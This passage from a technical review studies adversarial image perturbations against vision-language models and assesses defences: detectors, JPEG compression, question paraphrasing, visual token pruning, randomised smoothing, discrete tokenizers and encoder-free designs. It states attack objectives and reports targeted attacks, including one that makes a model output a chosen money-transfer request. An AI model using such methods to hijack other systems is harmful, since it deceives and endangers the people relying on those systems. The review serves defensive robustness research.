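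There are too many images within the perturbation budget to test them all, or even a meaningful share of them, so any guarantee has to be proved mathematically.

### Is continuous input the cause?

In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that images influence a model's output more than text does because visual input is continuous and text is discrete. They support this claim with an experiment and a proof, then demonstrate an attack based on it. This is a different group from the one that wrote *Break the Visual Perception*.

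The experiment either replaced words in the prompt with synonyms or added random noise to the image, and measured how much the probabilities of the output tokens changed. The noise changed them more. But there is no common scale for comparing the size of the two changes, so a researcher who added less noise or chose looser synonyms could get a different result. Synonyms are also an especially mild change because people choose them to preserve meaning.

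The proof compares two guaranteed radii, each a distance within which the model's output provably stays the same. Both come from randomised smoothing, which replaces a model's output with its most common output over many randomly altered copies of the input. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common output and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. For images with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and for text with random synonym substitutions controlled by a parameter $\omega$, the radii are

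$$R_{\text{img}}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right],\qquad R_{\text{text}}=\max\left\{\frac{1}{2\omega}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\ -\frac{1}{\omega}\ln(1-p_A+p_B)\right\}.$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28. Which radius is smaller depends on how much random change the researchers choose for each input, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the image radius is always smaller. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the image radius is $1.28\,\sigma$ and the text radius is $1.61/\omega$. For $\omega=1$, the image radius is smaller if $\sigma$ is 0.25 (0.32 against 1.61) but larger if $\sigma$ is 2 (2.56 against 1.61). Part of the proof by Wang and colleagues lets $p_A$ approach 1, although they assume elsewhere that it lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

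A Lipschitz constant can't show that the encoder enlarges perturbations, as another step in the argument claims, because it only sets an upper limit on how much they can grow. Similarly, a model with a small guaranteed radius may still be stable well beyond it.

The attack results are much stronger than the proof. Wang and colleagues tested four open models on 518 images by asking about an object that was present. On clean images, the models wrongly answered that it was absent in 0.3% to 6.7% of cases. With perturbations of 4/255, they did so in at least 99%. The researchers also tried to make the models produce exact sentences, and succeeded for about 90% of 500 combinations of prompt, image and target. They used a different search method for this task because ordinary PGD had failed at it on LLaVA. These results confirm that small changes to an image can control the output. They don't show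 that continuity is the reason, because the researchers did not search over text as thoroughly.

Each pixel value has only 256 levels, which means image input is not strictly continuous. But neighbouring levels have similar effects, so an attacker can follow the gradient and round the result to whole steps, usually without weakening the attack much. Token numbers have no such order, so entries 5,000 and 5,001 in a vocabulary may be unrelated words. This makes searching over text slower, though not impossible.

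Continuous input also doesn't explain why some encoders resist attacks much better than others. FARE, the adversarially trained version of CLIP, takes the same input as the original, yet LLaVA's captions held up much better under direct attack when it used FARE. Finely graded input makes damaging perturbations easier to find, but the encoder's training largely determines how much damage they do. Jain and colleagues also emphasize the encoder, noting that perturbations originally made for image classifiers can fool it. Whether a rounded, discrete representation inside the model helps has to be measured separately.

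### Detecting perturbed images

A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs, so a fair comparison sets every detector to the same false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags. Researchers often use 5%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors for adversarial images and defeated all ten by changing the loss that the attack optimised. An attacker who knows how a detector calculates its score can search for an image that both fools the model and scores as normal. A detector that depends on a neural network has the same kind of sensitive directions as the model it protects.

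*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for doubt. Suppose a classifier and a detector are robust together at distance $\varepsilon$, meaning that every image within $\varepsilon$ of a clean image either gets the right label or triggers the detector. Take a perturbed image $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of a clean image $x$. A new classifier could search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label the original classifier gives that image.

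If the detector accepts clean images, the search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is in range. Any other image the search finds lies within $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ of $x$, so its label must be right. A robust detector therefore implies a robust classifier at half the distance. Researchers have struggled for years to build robust classifiers, so claims of near-perfect detection deserve suspicion. The search isn't a usable defence, since with $\varepsilon$ = 4/255 it could cover up to $5^{602{,}112}$, or about $10^{420{,}858}$, images.

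Newer detectors use more of the model. HiddenDetect (2025) monitors safety-related activations inside the language model. Another recent detector, CIDER, which shares its name with the caption score, measures how denoising the image changes its similarity to the text. Both look for attempts to defeat a model's safety training, not for perturbations that only cause a wrong caption.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested three detectors on images from four attacks with a budget of 2/255. Feature Squeezing, from 2017, compares the model's predictions before and after simple changes to the image. Mahalanobis-Max, based on a 2018 method, measures how far the model's internal vectors lie from those of normal samples. The researchers' own detector, ML-ATD, follows activations through the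 encoder, the connector and the language model. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detectors caught these shares of the perturbed images:

| Attack | Feature Squeezing | Mahalanobis-Max | ML-ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 6.4% | 27.8% | 80.1% |
| CAGE | 14.7% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| CAA | 2.7% | 46.8% | 53.3% |
| FATA | 2.4% | 13.4% | 49.7% |

On two of the attacks, Feature Squeezing did worse than flagging images at random, even though this version measured changes relative to the correct answers, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. This is probably because CAA and FATA are designed to leave the model's ordinary answers intact, so the detector has little change to measure. ML-ATD did best, but the researchers set it up using examples of the attention-only attack. Its detection rate fell from 80.1% on that attack to 49.7% on FATA, which combines the same attention objective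 with a second one.

None of the four attacks in this test was designed to evade a detector. FATA's loss has no term for a detector's score, so an attacker who knew about the detector could probably do better. Yan and colleagues do not claim that ML-ATD is an optimal defence, and they leave stronger detectors to future work.

Even without an informed attacker, a 5% false positive rate causes problems when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are perturbed with FATA. ML-ATD would catch about 50 of them but also flag about 5,000 harmless images, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. The service could run a second test on flagged images instead of refusing them, but that test would need to be much more accurate.

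### Cleaning the image and rewording the question

A defence can also try to weaken a perturbation without detecting it. JPEG compression is a popular choice because the software already exists. It divides the image into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strengths of the fine patterns most heavily. Faint, noise-like perturbations often consist of such fine detail. Adding random noise can also help, as Malik and colleagues found with LLaVA.

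*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) changes the user's question instead of the image. The name stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation. A language model writes five versions of the question and splits each into three simpler ones, and the vision-language model answers all 15. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five results decides the final answer. In one example, an attack had changed the answer for a picture of a T-shirt to "jeans". The simpler questions were about the main object, its position and the kind of garment, and the vote restored "T-shirt".

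They compared PDA with other defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B under a white-box PGD attack at 2/255. Random augmentation makes random harmless changes to the image, and self-consistency takes a vote among several answers to the unchanged question. ImageNet-D consists of computer-generated pictures of objects.

| Defence | ImageNet-D, attacked | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 45% |
| Self-consistency | 32% | 49% |
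| JPEG compression | 51% | 68% |
| Random augmentation | 55% | 70% |
| PDA | 57% | 75% |
| JPEG compression and PDA | 61% | 77% |
| Random augmentation and PDA | 67% | 80% |

JPEG compression recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on both tests. The undefended model scored 62.5% and 86.2% on clean images. Self-consistency did poorly, which suggests that voting alone doesn't help much. PDA probably works because a perturbation computed for one prompt loses some of its effect when the prompt changes, as earlier experiments found.

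PDA helped much less with captions, as measured by CLIPScore, which computes similarity from CLIP embeddings. The attack lowered the score from 0.858 to 0.753, and PDA raised it only to 0.774, recovering about a fifth of the loss. A caption has to describe the whole scene, so there may be fewer independent ways to question the model about it. The full method also increased the time per image from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds in tests on ImageNet-D with the larger LLaVA model. A version that skips the decomposition and takes a simple vote needed 5.5 seconds.

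Unlike many defences, PDA faced an attacker who knew about it. Xu and colleagues ran attacks that maximised the average loss over random paraphrases $p$ and decompositions $d$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{p,d}\big[L(f_{\text{PDA}}(x+\delta;\,p,d),\,y)\big].$$

This prevents the search from relying on the exact wording of one question. PDA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell only from 75% to between 70% and 74%, depending on which random steps the attack included. On ImageNet-D it fell from 57% to between 53% and 55%.

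These small drops are less impressive than they look because the attacks seem to have been weak. The attack that averaged over both random steps should have been the strongest, yet it left VQAv2 accuracy at 74%, higher than the attacks that averaged over only one. The ordinary PGD attack also left the undefended model at 45% on VQAv2, and at 39% even with a budget of 8/255. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the same model to 2.9% at 2/255 with a longer, more thorough search. The two groups' clean scores differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap of 40 points is too large to ignore. PDA's true worst-case accuracy is probably much lower than 70%.

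Rewording the question also cannot recover an object that the patch tokens no longer represent. An encoder-only attack such as VEAttack changes those tokens, and all 15 questions use the same ones. Xu's tests did include attacks transferred from other models, and PDA raised VQAv2 accuracy under these attacks by two to four percentage points. On GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, it added six to ten points. Some of this gain may be general improvement rather than resistance to perturbations, since PDA also raised LLaVA's accuracy on clean ImageNet-D pictures from 62.5% to 75.8%.

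The adaptive attacks targeted only PDA's random wording, so they don't show how well JPEG compression works against an attacker who knows about it. JPEG rounds values, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which blocks a simple gradient search. But an attacker can use a smooth approximation of the compression step, and damaging images that survive compression may still exist. A score from a test where the attacker is unaware of the compression is therefore only an upper estimate of how well it protects a model.

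### Removing suspicious visual tokens

In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a plausibility check for vectors. Their method removes the visual tokens that seem least related to the text. At a chosen layer of the language model, it gives each visual token $v_j$ the distance

$$D(v_j)=\min_{t\in S}\big(-a(t,v_j)\big),$$

where $S$ is the last half of the text tokens and $a(t,v_j)$ is the attention that text token $t$ gives to $v_j$, averaged over all heads. A token has a small distance if at least one of these text tokens gives it a lot of attention. The method removes a fixed share of the tokens with the largest distances. As a check, the researchers confirmed that the removed tokens also had a lower cosine similarity to the text than the ones that remained.

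Most of the tests used harmful requests, not pixel perturbations. On SafeBench, a set of such requests presented through images, Qwen2.5-VL refused 19.0% of them without the method and 31.5% with it. Removing the tokens with the smallest distances instead made the model much less safe, so the choice of tokens matters.

There is little evidence on perturbations. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL with images that other researchers had computed on the earlier model Qwen2-VL, and the attacker knew neither the exact model nor the defence. Without any defence, Qwen2.5-VL refused more than 90% of the requests, so the perturbations had mostly failed to transfer. The method raised refusals from 92.3% to 97.1% at a budget of 16/255 and from 90.4% to 99.0% at 64/255. It also lowered the score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, from 861 to 753, because it removed some tokens that contained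 text.

An attacker who knows how a system chooses tokens can try to manipulate the choice. Developers already remove or merge visual tokens to save computation, and several 2026 papers show that this creates a new weakness. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) introduced CAA, one of the attacks in the detector comparison, and found that models become more vulnerable as the system keeps fewer tokens. According to *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026), CAA changes the ranking that decides which tokens remain, and Safety-Aware Pruning tries to limit such risks.

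FATA, Yan's attack, needs only the vision encoder's weights. It finds the 64 patches that get the most attention from the class token on the clean image. It then lowers that attention while keeping the directions of the patches' vectors close to the originals. A model that uses all the visual tokens still gets the information it needs, but a system that keeps only the highest-ranked tokens may discard that information.

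At 2/255, FATA lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the model used all 576 visual tokens. The loss grew to 9.3 points with 64 tokens and 15.6 with 16, each compared with clean images at the same number of tokens. On Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, an adapted version of the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points with all tokens but by 16.6 after heavy compression. A developer who tested either model only without compression would have missed most of the loss.

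Part of this effect is general fragility, as compressed models seem to be sensitive even to perturbations that aren't designed to exploit compression. Of the LLaVA answers that were correct in all the comparison conditions, 22.1% became wrong under FATA combined with compression, but 14.5% also became wrong with a perturbation that only preserved the vectors' directions and wasn't designed to lower attention.

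These results don't directly contradict those of Gu's team, because Yan's compressors mostly select or merge tokens using information from the image, while Gu's method selects them at a middle layer of the language model using the text. Gu's team also found that an existing compression method called FastV reduced Qwen2.5-VL's refusals on SafeBench from 19% to zero. Removing tokens therefore doesn't protect a model by itself, and nobody has shown that Gu's selection rule still works when an attacker targets it.

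### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. In the standard form, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019, the defence adds normally distributed noise to the pixels of many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. An attacker can change the image but cannot predict the noise. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, and therefore the share of copies that receive each label.

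The guaranteed radius is $R_{\text{img}}$ from the formula above. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two leading labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Then

$$R=\frac{0.25}{2}\,\big[1.28-(-1.28)\big]\approx 0.32 .$$

No perturbation shorter than 0.32 can change the result. Length here means the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes all 602,112 values of a 448 × 448 image by the full 4/255, the length is

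$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{602{,}112}\approx 12.2,$$

which is 38 times the guaranteed radius. A radius of 0.32 covers full changes of 4/255 to only about 417 values, fewer than the 588 in a single patch. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the whole image, the guarantee would cover only about a tenth of one brightness step.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. On a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 makes a photograph very grainy. With the same probabilities, covering a length of 12.2 would take a standard deviation of 9.5. The picture would disappear, so the classifier could not keep its 90% share of the votes.

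A better proof wouldn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kumar, Levine and colleagues that limits any guarantee from this kind of noise. For a cap on the change to each of $d$ pixel values, the largest possible radius satisfies

$$r_\infty\le\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{1-p_A}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{p_B}}\right).$$

With the numbers above, the limit is about 0.5/255. Two different 8-bit images must differ by at least 1/255 somewhere, so a guarantee of this form would not cover even one altered image. Because $d$ is in the denominator, the limit also shrinks as the resolution rises, and models are moving to larger images.

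Smoothing also takes a lot of compute. The defender has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample of noisy copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, the defender needs 66 of them to be 99.9% sure that $p_A$ is at least 0.9. Each copy requires a full run of the model, so a vision-language model that normally answers in a few seconds would need minutes.

The vote also needs outputs that can match exactly. Answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions can, but two good captions of the same photograph rarely use identical words, so no caption may win a clear majority. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by analyzing only the first token of the answer. PDA borrows the idea of voting and uses a language model to merge free-text answers, but it varies the question rather than the pixels, so its vote guarantees no radius for the image.

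## Do discrete image tokens or encoder-free models remove the weakness?

Developers can also change how an image enters the language model, rather than checking or cleaning the image. A discrete image tokenizer rounds the encoder's vectors to entries in a fixed list, which makes the model's image input more like text. An encoder-free model has no separate vision encoder for an attacker to target. In tests on tokenizers, rounding alone gave almost no protection. Researchers have mostly measured the accuracy and training cost of encoder-free models, so any claim about their resistance to attacks is an inference.

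### Rounding to the nearest entry

A discrete tokenizer begins with an ordinary encoder that turns the image into vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$. It then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of $K$ learned vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$:

$$q_i=\arg\min_{k}\ \|h_i-e_k\|_2 .$$

The rest of the system receives only the chosen entries. A second network, the detokenizer, can turn them back into a picture, so these tokenizers are popular in models that both read and generate images.

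A codebook might have three entries in two dimensions, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). A patch with the vector (0.48, 0.10) lies 0.49 from A and 0.53 from B, so it becomes token A. If a perturbation shifts the vector by 0.04 to (0.52, 0.10), the two distances swap and the token becomes B. The language model then receives a vector that has moved by 1.00, which is 25 times the original shift. A patch at (0.10, 0.10) can shift by 0.30 to (0.40, 0.10) and still become token A, so the language model receives the same vector as before.

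Rounding therefore removes shifts that stay within a boundary and can enlarge those that cross one. It protects a model only if a perturbation moves the encoder's vectors less than the distance to the nearest boundary, and earlier measurements showed that perturbations can move an ordinary encoder's vectors a long way.

The list of possible tokens can also be very long. UniTok, a tokenizer from 2025, builds each token from eight codebooks with 4,096 entries each, which allows $4{,}096^8\approx 8\times10^{28}$ combinations. Checking that each token is on the list would not detect a perturbed image, because every image produces valid tokens.

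Rounding to a codebook blocks a simple gradient search, just as the rounding in JPEG compression does. Developers face the same problem when they train a tokenizer, and attackers can also use their standard solution, the straight-through estimator. It rounds as usual in the forward pass but computes gradients in the backward pass as if the rounding step did nothing.

### Attacks on tokenizers

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, describe their work as the first systematic study of this question. They tested three tokenizers. TiTok represents an image with 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, FlexTok can vary the number of tokens, and UniTok was trained on 1.28 billion image-text pairs. Among larger models, FuseLIP uses TiTok to produce joint embeddings of images and text, and UniTok-MLLM combines UniTok with a 7-billion-parameter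 language model.

The researchers' own attack ignores the rounding step. It pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original values:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\|h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

This attack doesn't need the codebook, the language model or any labels. For comparison, they also ran end-to-end attacks, which use the whole system and the correct answers. These attacks used the straight-through estimator to get past the rounding. The table shows the accuracy remaining at a budget of 2/255. Imagenette consists of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, and Caltech101 is a set of object photographs.

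| Model and test | Clean | Tokenizer-only attack | End-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, Imagenette | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| UniTok, Caltech101 | 85.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| UniTok, ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok-MLLM, VQAv2 | 73.2% | 43.9% | 14.4% |
| FuseLIP with TiTok, Imagenette | 93.6% | 70.5% | 2.6% |

On classification with UniTok, attacking the tokenizer alone does nearly as much damage as attacking the whole system. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say this holds in most of their comparisons, which also included classifiers built on TiTok and FlexTok, though the gap between the two attacks is larger at small perturbation budgets. FuseLIP is a clear exception. Even at 4/255, its accuracy was 37.6% under the tokenizer-only attack and 0% under the end-to-end attack.

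On questions about images, the results are close to those for LLaVA, which has no rounding step. The tokenizer-only attack reduced UniTok-MLLM's VQAv2 accuracy to 43.9% at 2/255 and 38.1% at 4/255. VEAttack, the comparable attack on LLaVA's encoder, reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 42.9% and 38.4%. UniTok-MLLM kept slightly more accuracy than LLaVA under end-to-end attacks (14.4% compared with 2.9% at 2/255), but too little to be considered robust. The two end-to-end attacks were not identical, and the approximate gradient may have made the search on UniTok-MLLM less effective.

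The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of damage, because tokens can change without making the answer wrong. When the tokenizer-only attack failed to fool FuseLIP at 4/255, it still changed 125 or 126 of the 128 tokens on average. The new entries may have been close to the old ones, so the image kept roughly the same meaning.

Reconstructing an image from its tokens shows more clearly what an attack has changed. After 2,500 search steps at 4/255 and 8/255, TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted, while the subjects in FlexTok's were still clearly recognisable. Yet the attacks were about equally effective against classifiers built on the two tokenizers. Evidently, a token sequence can preserve enough of the image for a recognisable reconstruction and still mislead a classifier. This also happened with UniTok when an end-to-end attack targeted a specific wrong class. The attacked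 image's label changed, but its reconstruction still looked like the original and was labelled correctly.

Targeted attacks can also make the model describe a different picture from the one it is given. Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the encoder's vectors towards those of a target image, using 2,000 steps at 4/255 and no access to the language model. In their examples, UniTok-MLLM described a still life of fruit as a Samoyed dog and a train at a station as a panda. With access to the whole model, they also made it output exact sentences they had chosen, including a request to transfer money. They give only selected examples and no success rates, but these show that rounding doesn't prevent such attacks.

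### Training the tokenizer to resist

The same study adapts a method that Schlarmann and colleagues developed for CLIP. It trains the tokenizer's encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same vectors as the original encoder gives the clean image. If $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights, the training objective for each image is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\|h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta)-h_i^{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

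The inner search takes ten steps to find a damaging perturbation, and the outer one adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that perturbation's effect. The researchers trained for one pass through ImageNet and left the codebook and all later components unchanged, so the new tokenizer can replace the old one directly. The encoder doesn't have to reproduce the original vectors exactly, because vectors that are close enough still round to the same tokens.

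These are the results for UniTok under end-to-end attacks, before and after training with perturbations of up to 8/255. OK-VQA and GQA are two more sets of questions about images.

| Test | Original: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Fine-tuned: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 91.5% | 82.7% |
| Caltech101 | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.4% | 63.5% | 43.9% |
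| ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| VQAv2 | 73.2% | 14.4% | 8.5% | 62.7% | 52.4% | 46.6% |
| OK-VQA | 59.6% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 49.2% | 40.3% | 32.8% |
| GQA | 68.0% | 13.4% | 10.0% | 65.4% | 48.4% | 38.8% |

The Imagenette figures are impressive, but they overstate the tokenizer's robustness because the test has only ten easy classes, all from the dataset used for fine-tuning. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the fine-tuned tokenizer lost nine points of clean accuracy and was only 23.6% accurate under attack at 4/255. The question-answering results are more encouraging because the fine-tuning used no questions and did not involve the language model.

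The tokenizer loses more clean accuracy when it is trained on larger perturbations. Training UniTok at 4/255 left its clean ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 66.9%, but accuracy fell to 10.5% under an attack of the same size. Training at 16/255 reduced clean accuracy to 42.3% and gave no better accuracy under attack than training at 8/255.

Attacks on the tokenizer alone make the fine-tuned versions look more robust than they are. On average, these attacks changed none of the 128 tokens in the versions of TiTok trained at 8/255 or more. End-to-end attacks at the same budgets still caused many errors. The later parts of FuseLIP receive only the tokens, so each of these errors required changing at least one token. The tokenizer-only attacks must therefore have missed damaging perturbations, and the end-to-end scores are a better measure of these tokenizers' robustness.

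The researchers also compared their method, which trains the tokenizer on its own, with adversarial training of a whole classifier. The whole classifier did better on the task it was trained for, with 79.4% accuracy on Imagenette under attack at 2/255, compared with 64.4% for their method. But when they moved the classifier's tokenizer into FuseLIP, accuracy under attack on two image-retrieval tests was only about 10% and 22%, compared with 42% and 48% for the tokenizer trained on its own. Their method also took less than half as long per training example.

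### How encoder-free models take in an image

Encoder-free models have no separate vision encoder, so the language model's own layers process the image. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models, of which only Gemma 4 12B is encoder-free. The larger models use a vision transformer with 550 million parameters.

Gemma 4 12B cuts an image into patches of 48 × 48 pixels, each described by 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers. A single learned matrix turns each patch into a vector of 3,840 numbers, the size the language model uses. The model adds information about the patch's row and column, normalises the result, and processes it in the same 48 layers as the text. The image-specific part has 35 million parameters.

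The models in the NEO family do slightly more before the shared layers. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Words*, write the first step as

$$x_v=\operatorname{Conv}_2\big(\operatorname{GELU}(\operatorname{Conv}_1(I))+\operatorname{PE}\big),$$

where $I$ is the image and PE is position information. The first convolution produces a vector for every 16 × 16 pixels, and the second merges 2 × 2 of these, so each visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels. Within an image, every visual token can attend to every other, as in a vision transformer.

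NEO's shared layers start as two groups. The later layers come from Qwen3, an existing language model. The earlier layers, called the "pre-Buffer", are new and start with random weights. There are 12 of them in the 2-billion-parameter version and six in the 9-billion-parameter version. The developers first train mainly the pre-Buffer, on 345 million captioned images, so that the language model keeps its skills. They then train all the layers together as one network.

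Encoder-free models can compete with models that have encoders. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the successor, NEO-ov, with Qwen3-VL, an encoder-based model of about the same size. The 2-billion-parameter NEO-ov scores 83.1 to Qwen3-VL's 79.1 on questions about charts and 54.7 to 53.4 on college-level problems, but trails 91.2 to 93.3 on questions about documents and 81.2 to 85.8 on OCRBench.

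### An encoder inside the language model

An encoder-free model still needs some layers to turn pixels into information about objects. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) looked for these layers in Gemma 4 12B and in Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines. They ran 797 photographs through Gemma, placing a matching caption, mismatched captions or blank space before each one. If a layer acts as an image encoder, its vectors for a photograph should be much the same in all three cases.

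The comparison used centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities. It stayed close to 1 up to layer 12 of Gemma's 48 layers and then dropped quickly. In Inkling-Small, the image vectors hardly depended on the text for the first ten of 42 layers, and only slightly after that.

Harwath and colleagues also tested the models on 1,142 questions that require both an image and a sound recording. They kept the text, image and sound separate through the early layers and joined them afterwards. The models answered as accurately as when they processed everything together from the start. The early layers therefore do much the same job as a separate encoder, although they were not designed as one.

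### What a pretrained encoder adds

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measures how much the image helps a model predict the accompanying text. It compares the prediction loss with the real image, the same image with its 32 × 32 pixel patches shuffled, and a plain grey image. The drop in loss from grey to shuffled reflects information in the individual patches, such as colours and textures, while the drop from shuffled to real reflects the patches' arrangement, which a model needs for reading.

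They trained a small language model of 323 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, once with a simple matrix for the patches and once with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. On images of documents, the losses were:

| Image | Without encoder | With SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Shuffled patches | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Real image | 1.52 | 0.92 |

The encoder's advantage appeared only when the patches were in the right order, and the same was true for most other kinds of image. When the model had to give digits from a document, access to the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two to three percentage points without it. So the pretrained encoder mainly helps the model use the layout of an image, especially to read.

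Large encoder-free models can learn this too. On the same documents, the benefit from the arrangement of the patches was 0.53 to 0.76 in Gemma 4 12B and the final versions of NEO and Mono-InternVL, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 in recent encoder-based models. These public models received far more training than the small ones in the experiment, and several started from an already trained language model, so we can't tell from this comparison which factor made the difference.

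### Does the gap close with scale?

Two controlled studies disagree on this. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 11 sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion parameters, with and without a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder. The encoder-free models needed more compute to reach the same performance throughout the measured range, about 1.6 times as much at the top end, but they improved faster as compute increased. By extending the fitted curves, the researchers predict that the encoder-free models will catch up at about $6\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what developers use to train a leading model. Catching up on reading text, captioning and understanding screenshots would take considerably more compute.

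Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found no sign that encoder-free models catch up. When they trained every component from scratch on the same data, encoder-free models needed about three times the compute to match encoder-based ones at every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. Their training runs used up to $2.9\times10^{22}$ operations, well beyond the point where Chen's curves cross.

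Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues measured prediction loss on text that accompanies images, and Ge's results show that this loss can fall a lot without the model making much use of the image. Brown and colleagues mainly measured how accurately models answered questions about images, although they found the same gap in caption loss. Brown's longest runs also trained small models on a lot of data, which Chen's team found delays the crossover. The persistent gap deserves more weight for now because it was measured, while the crossover is an extrapolation.

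Brown's team also separated the effect of having an encoder from that of pretraining it. An encoder trained from scratch with the language model did as well as a pretrained one for the same total compute. Making the encoder-free language model larger by the same 0.4 billion parameters left its average score on image questions at about 39, compared with 44.4 with an encoder. When the team instead put those parameters into the first eight layers and reserved them for visual tokens, the score rose to 45.0.

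Ge and colleagues found that an encoder with random starting weights gave no advantage, but they trained it for only 8 billion tokens, while Brown's runs lasted for the equivalent of 56 billion to 1.1 trillion. Pretraining probably gives a model an early advantage that long joint training can eliminate.

### What changes for an attacker

A brief literature search found no tests of encoder-free models against adversarial perturbations, so the consequences described here are inferred from the design of these models and from attacks on other models.

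The main change is that an attacker can no longer rely on a public encoder that many products share. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that a single universal pattern can work on several models that share an encoder. Gemma 4 12B has no weights that match CLIP's, so a perturbation computed on CLIP would probably transfer to it no better than it does between unrelated encoders.

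This protection depends on keeping the weights private. Google published those of Gemma 4 12B, so an attacker can compute perturbations directly on the model and use them against products built on it. Encoder-free models may also come to share components with each other. NEO's developers offer its pre-Buffer for reuse, and NEO-ov started from it. Some other encoder-free models are trained to imitate a pretrained encoder, which could pass on some of its weaknesses.

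An encoder-free model is still fully differentiable from pixels to answer, with no rounding step for an attacker to work around. Next-word training is also no more protective than CLIP's training, because neither directly requires similar images to have similar vectors.

Large patches could make the first step more sensitive. Each entry of Gemma's patch vector depends on 6,912 pixel values, compared with 588 in Muse Glimmer. In the simple weighted sum from earlier, a perfectly aligned perturbation therefore moves an entry up to 83 times as far as random noise does in Gemma, and up to 24 times as far in Muse Glimmer. Normalisation and the later layers could reduce or increase this effect, so the effect doesn't predict the model's overall robustness.

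An attacker could also treat the early layers as an encoder. The image vectors in Gemma's first 12 layers hardly depend on the text, so a perturbation that disturbs them should affect the answers to many different questions, much as VEAttack does with LLaVA. Zini and colleagues found that attacking only the encoder takes far less memory and computing time than going through the whole model. Attacking Gemma's early layers would take more computation than attacking a separate encoder, because those 12 layers, a quarter of the total, contain about 2.7 billion parameters, five times as many as the encoder in Gemma's larger siblings. An attacker with suitable hardware could still do it.

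Developers can avoid using the same encoder as other models without removing the encoder altogether. Brown's results suggest that they can train their own from scratch without losing accuracy, and if they keep its weights private, an outside attacker has no exact copy to work on. Kimi K3, a recent model from Moonshot AI, has an encoder trained from scratch. Thinking Machines has returned to using encoders, and its Inkling 2 Small has one with 292 million parameters.

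## Can encoders be trained to resist perturbations?

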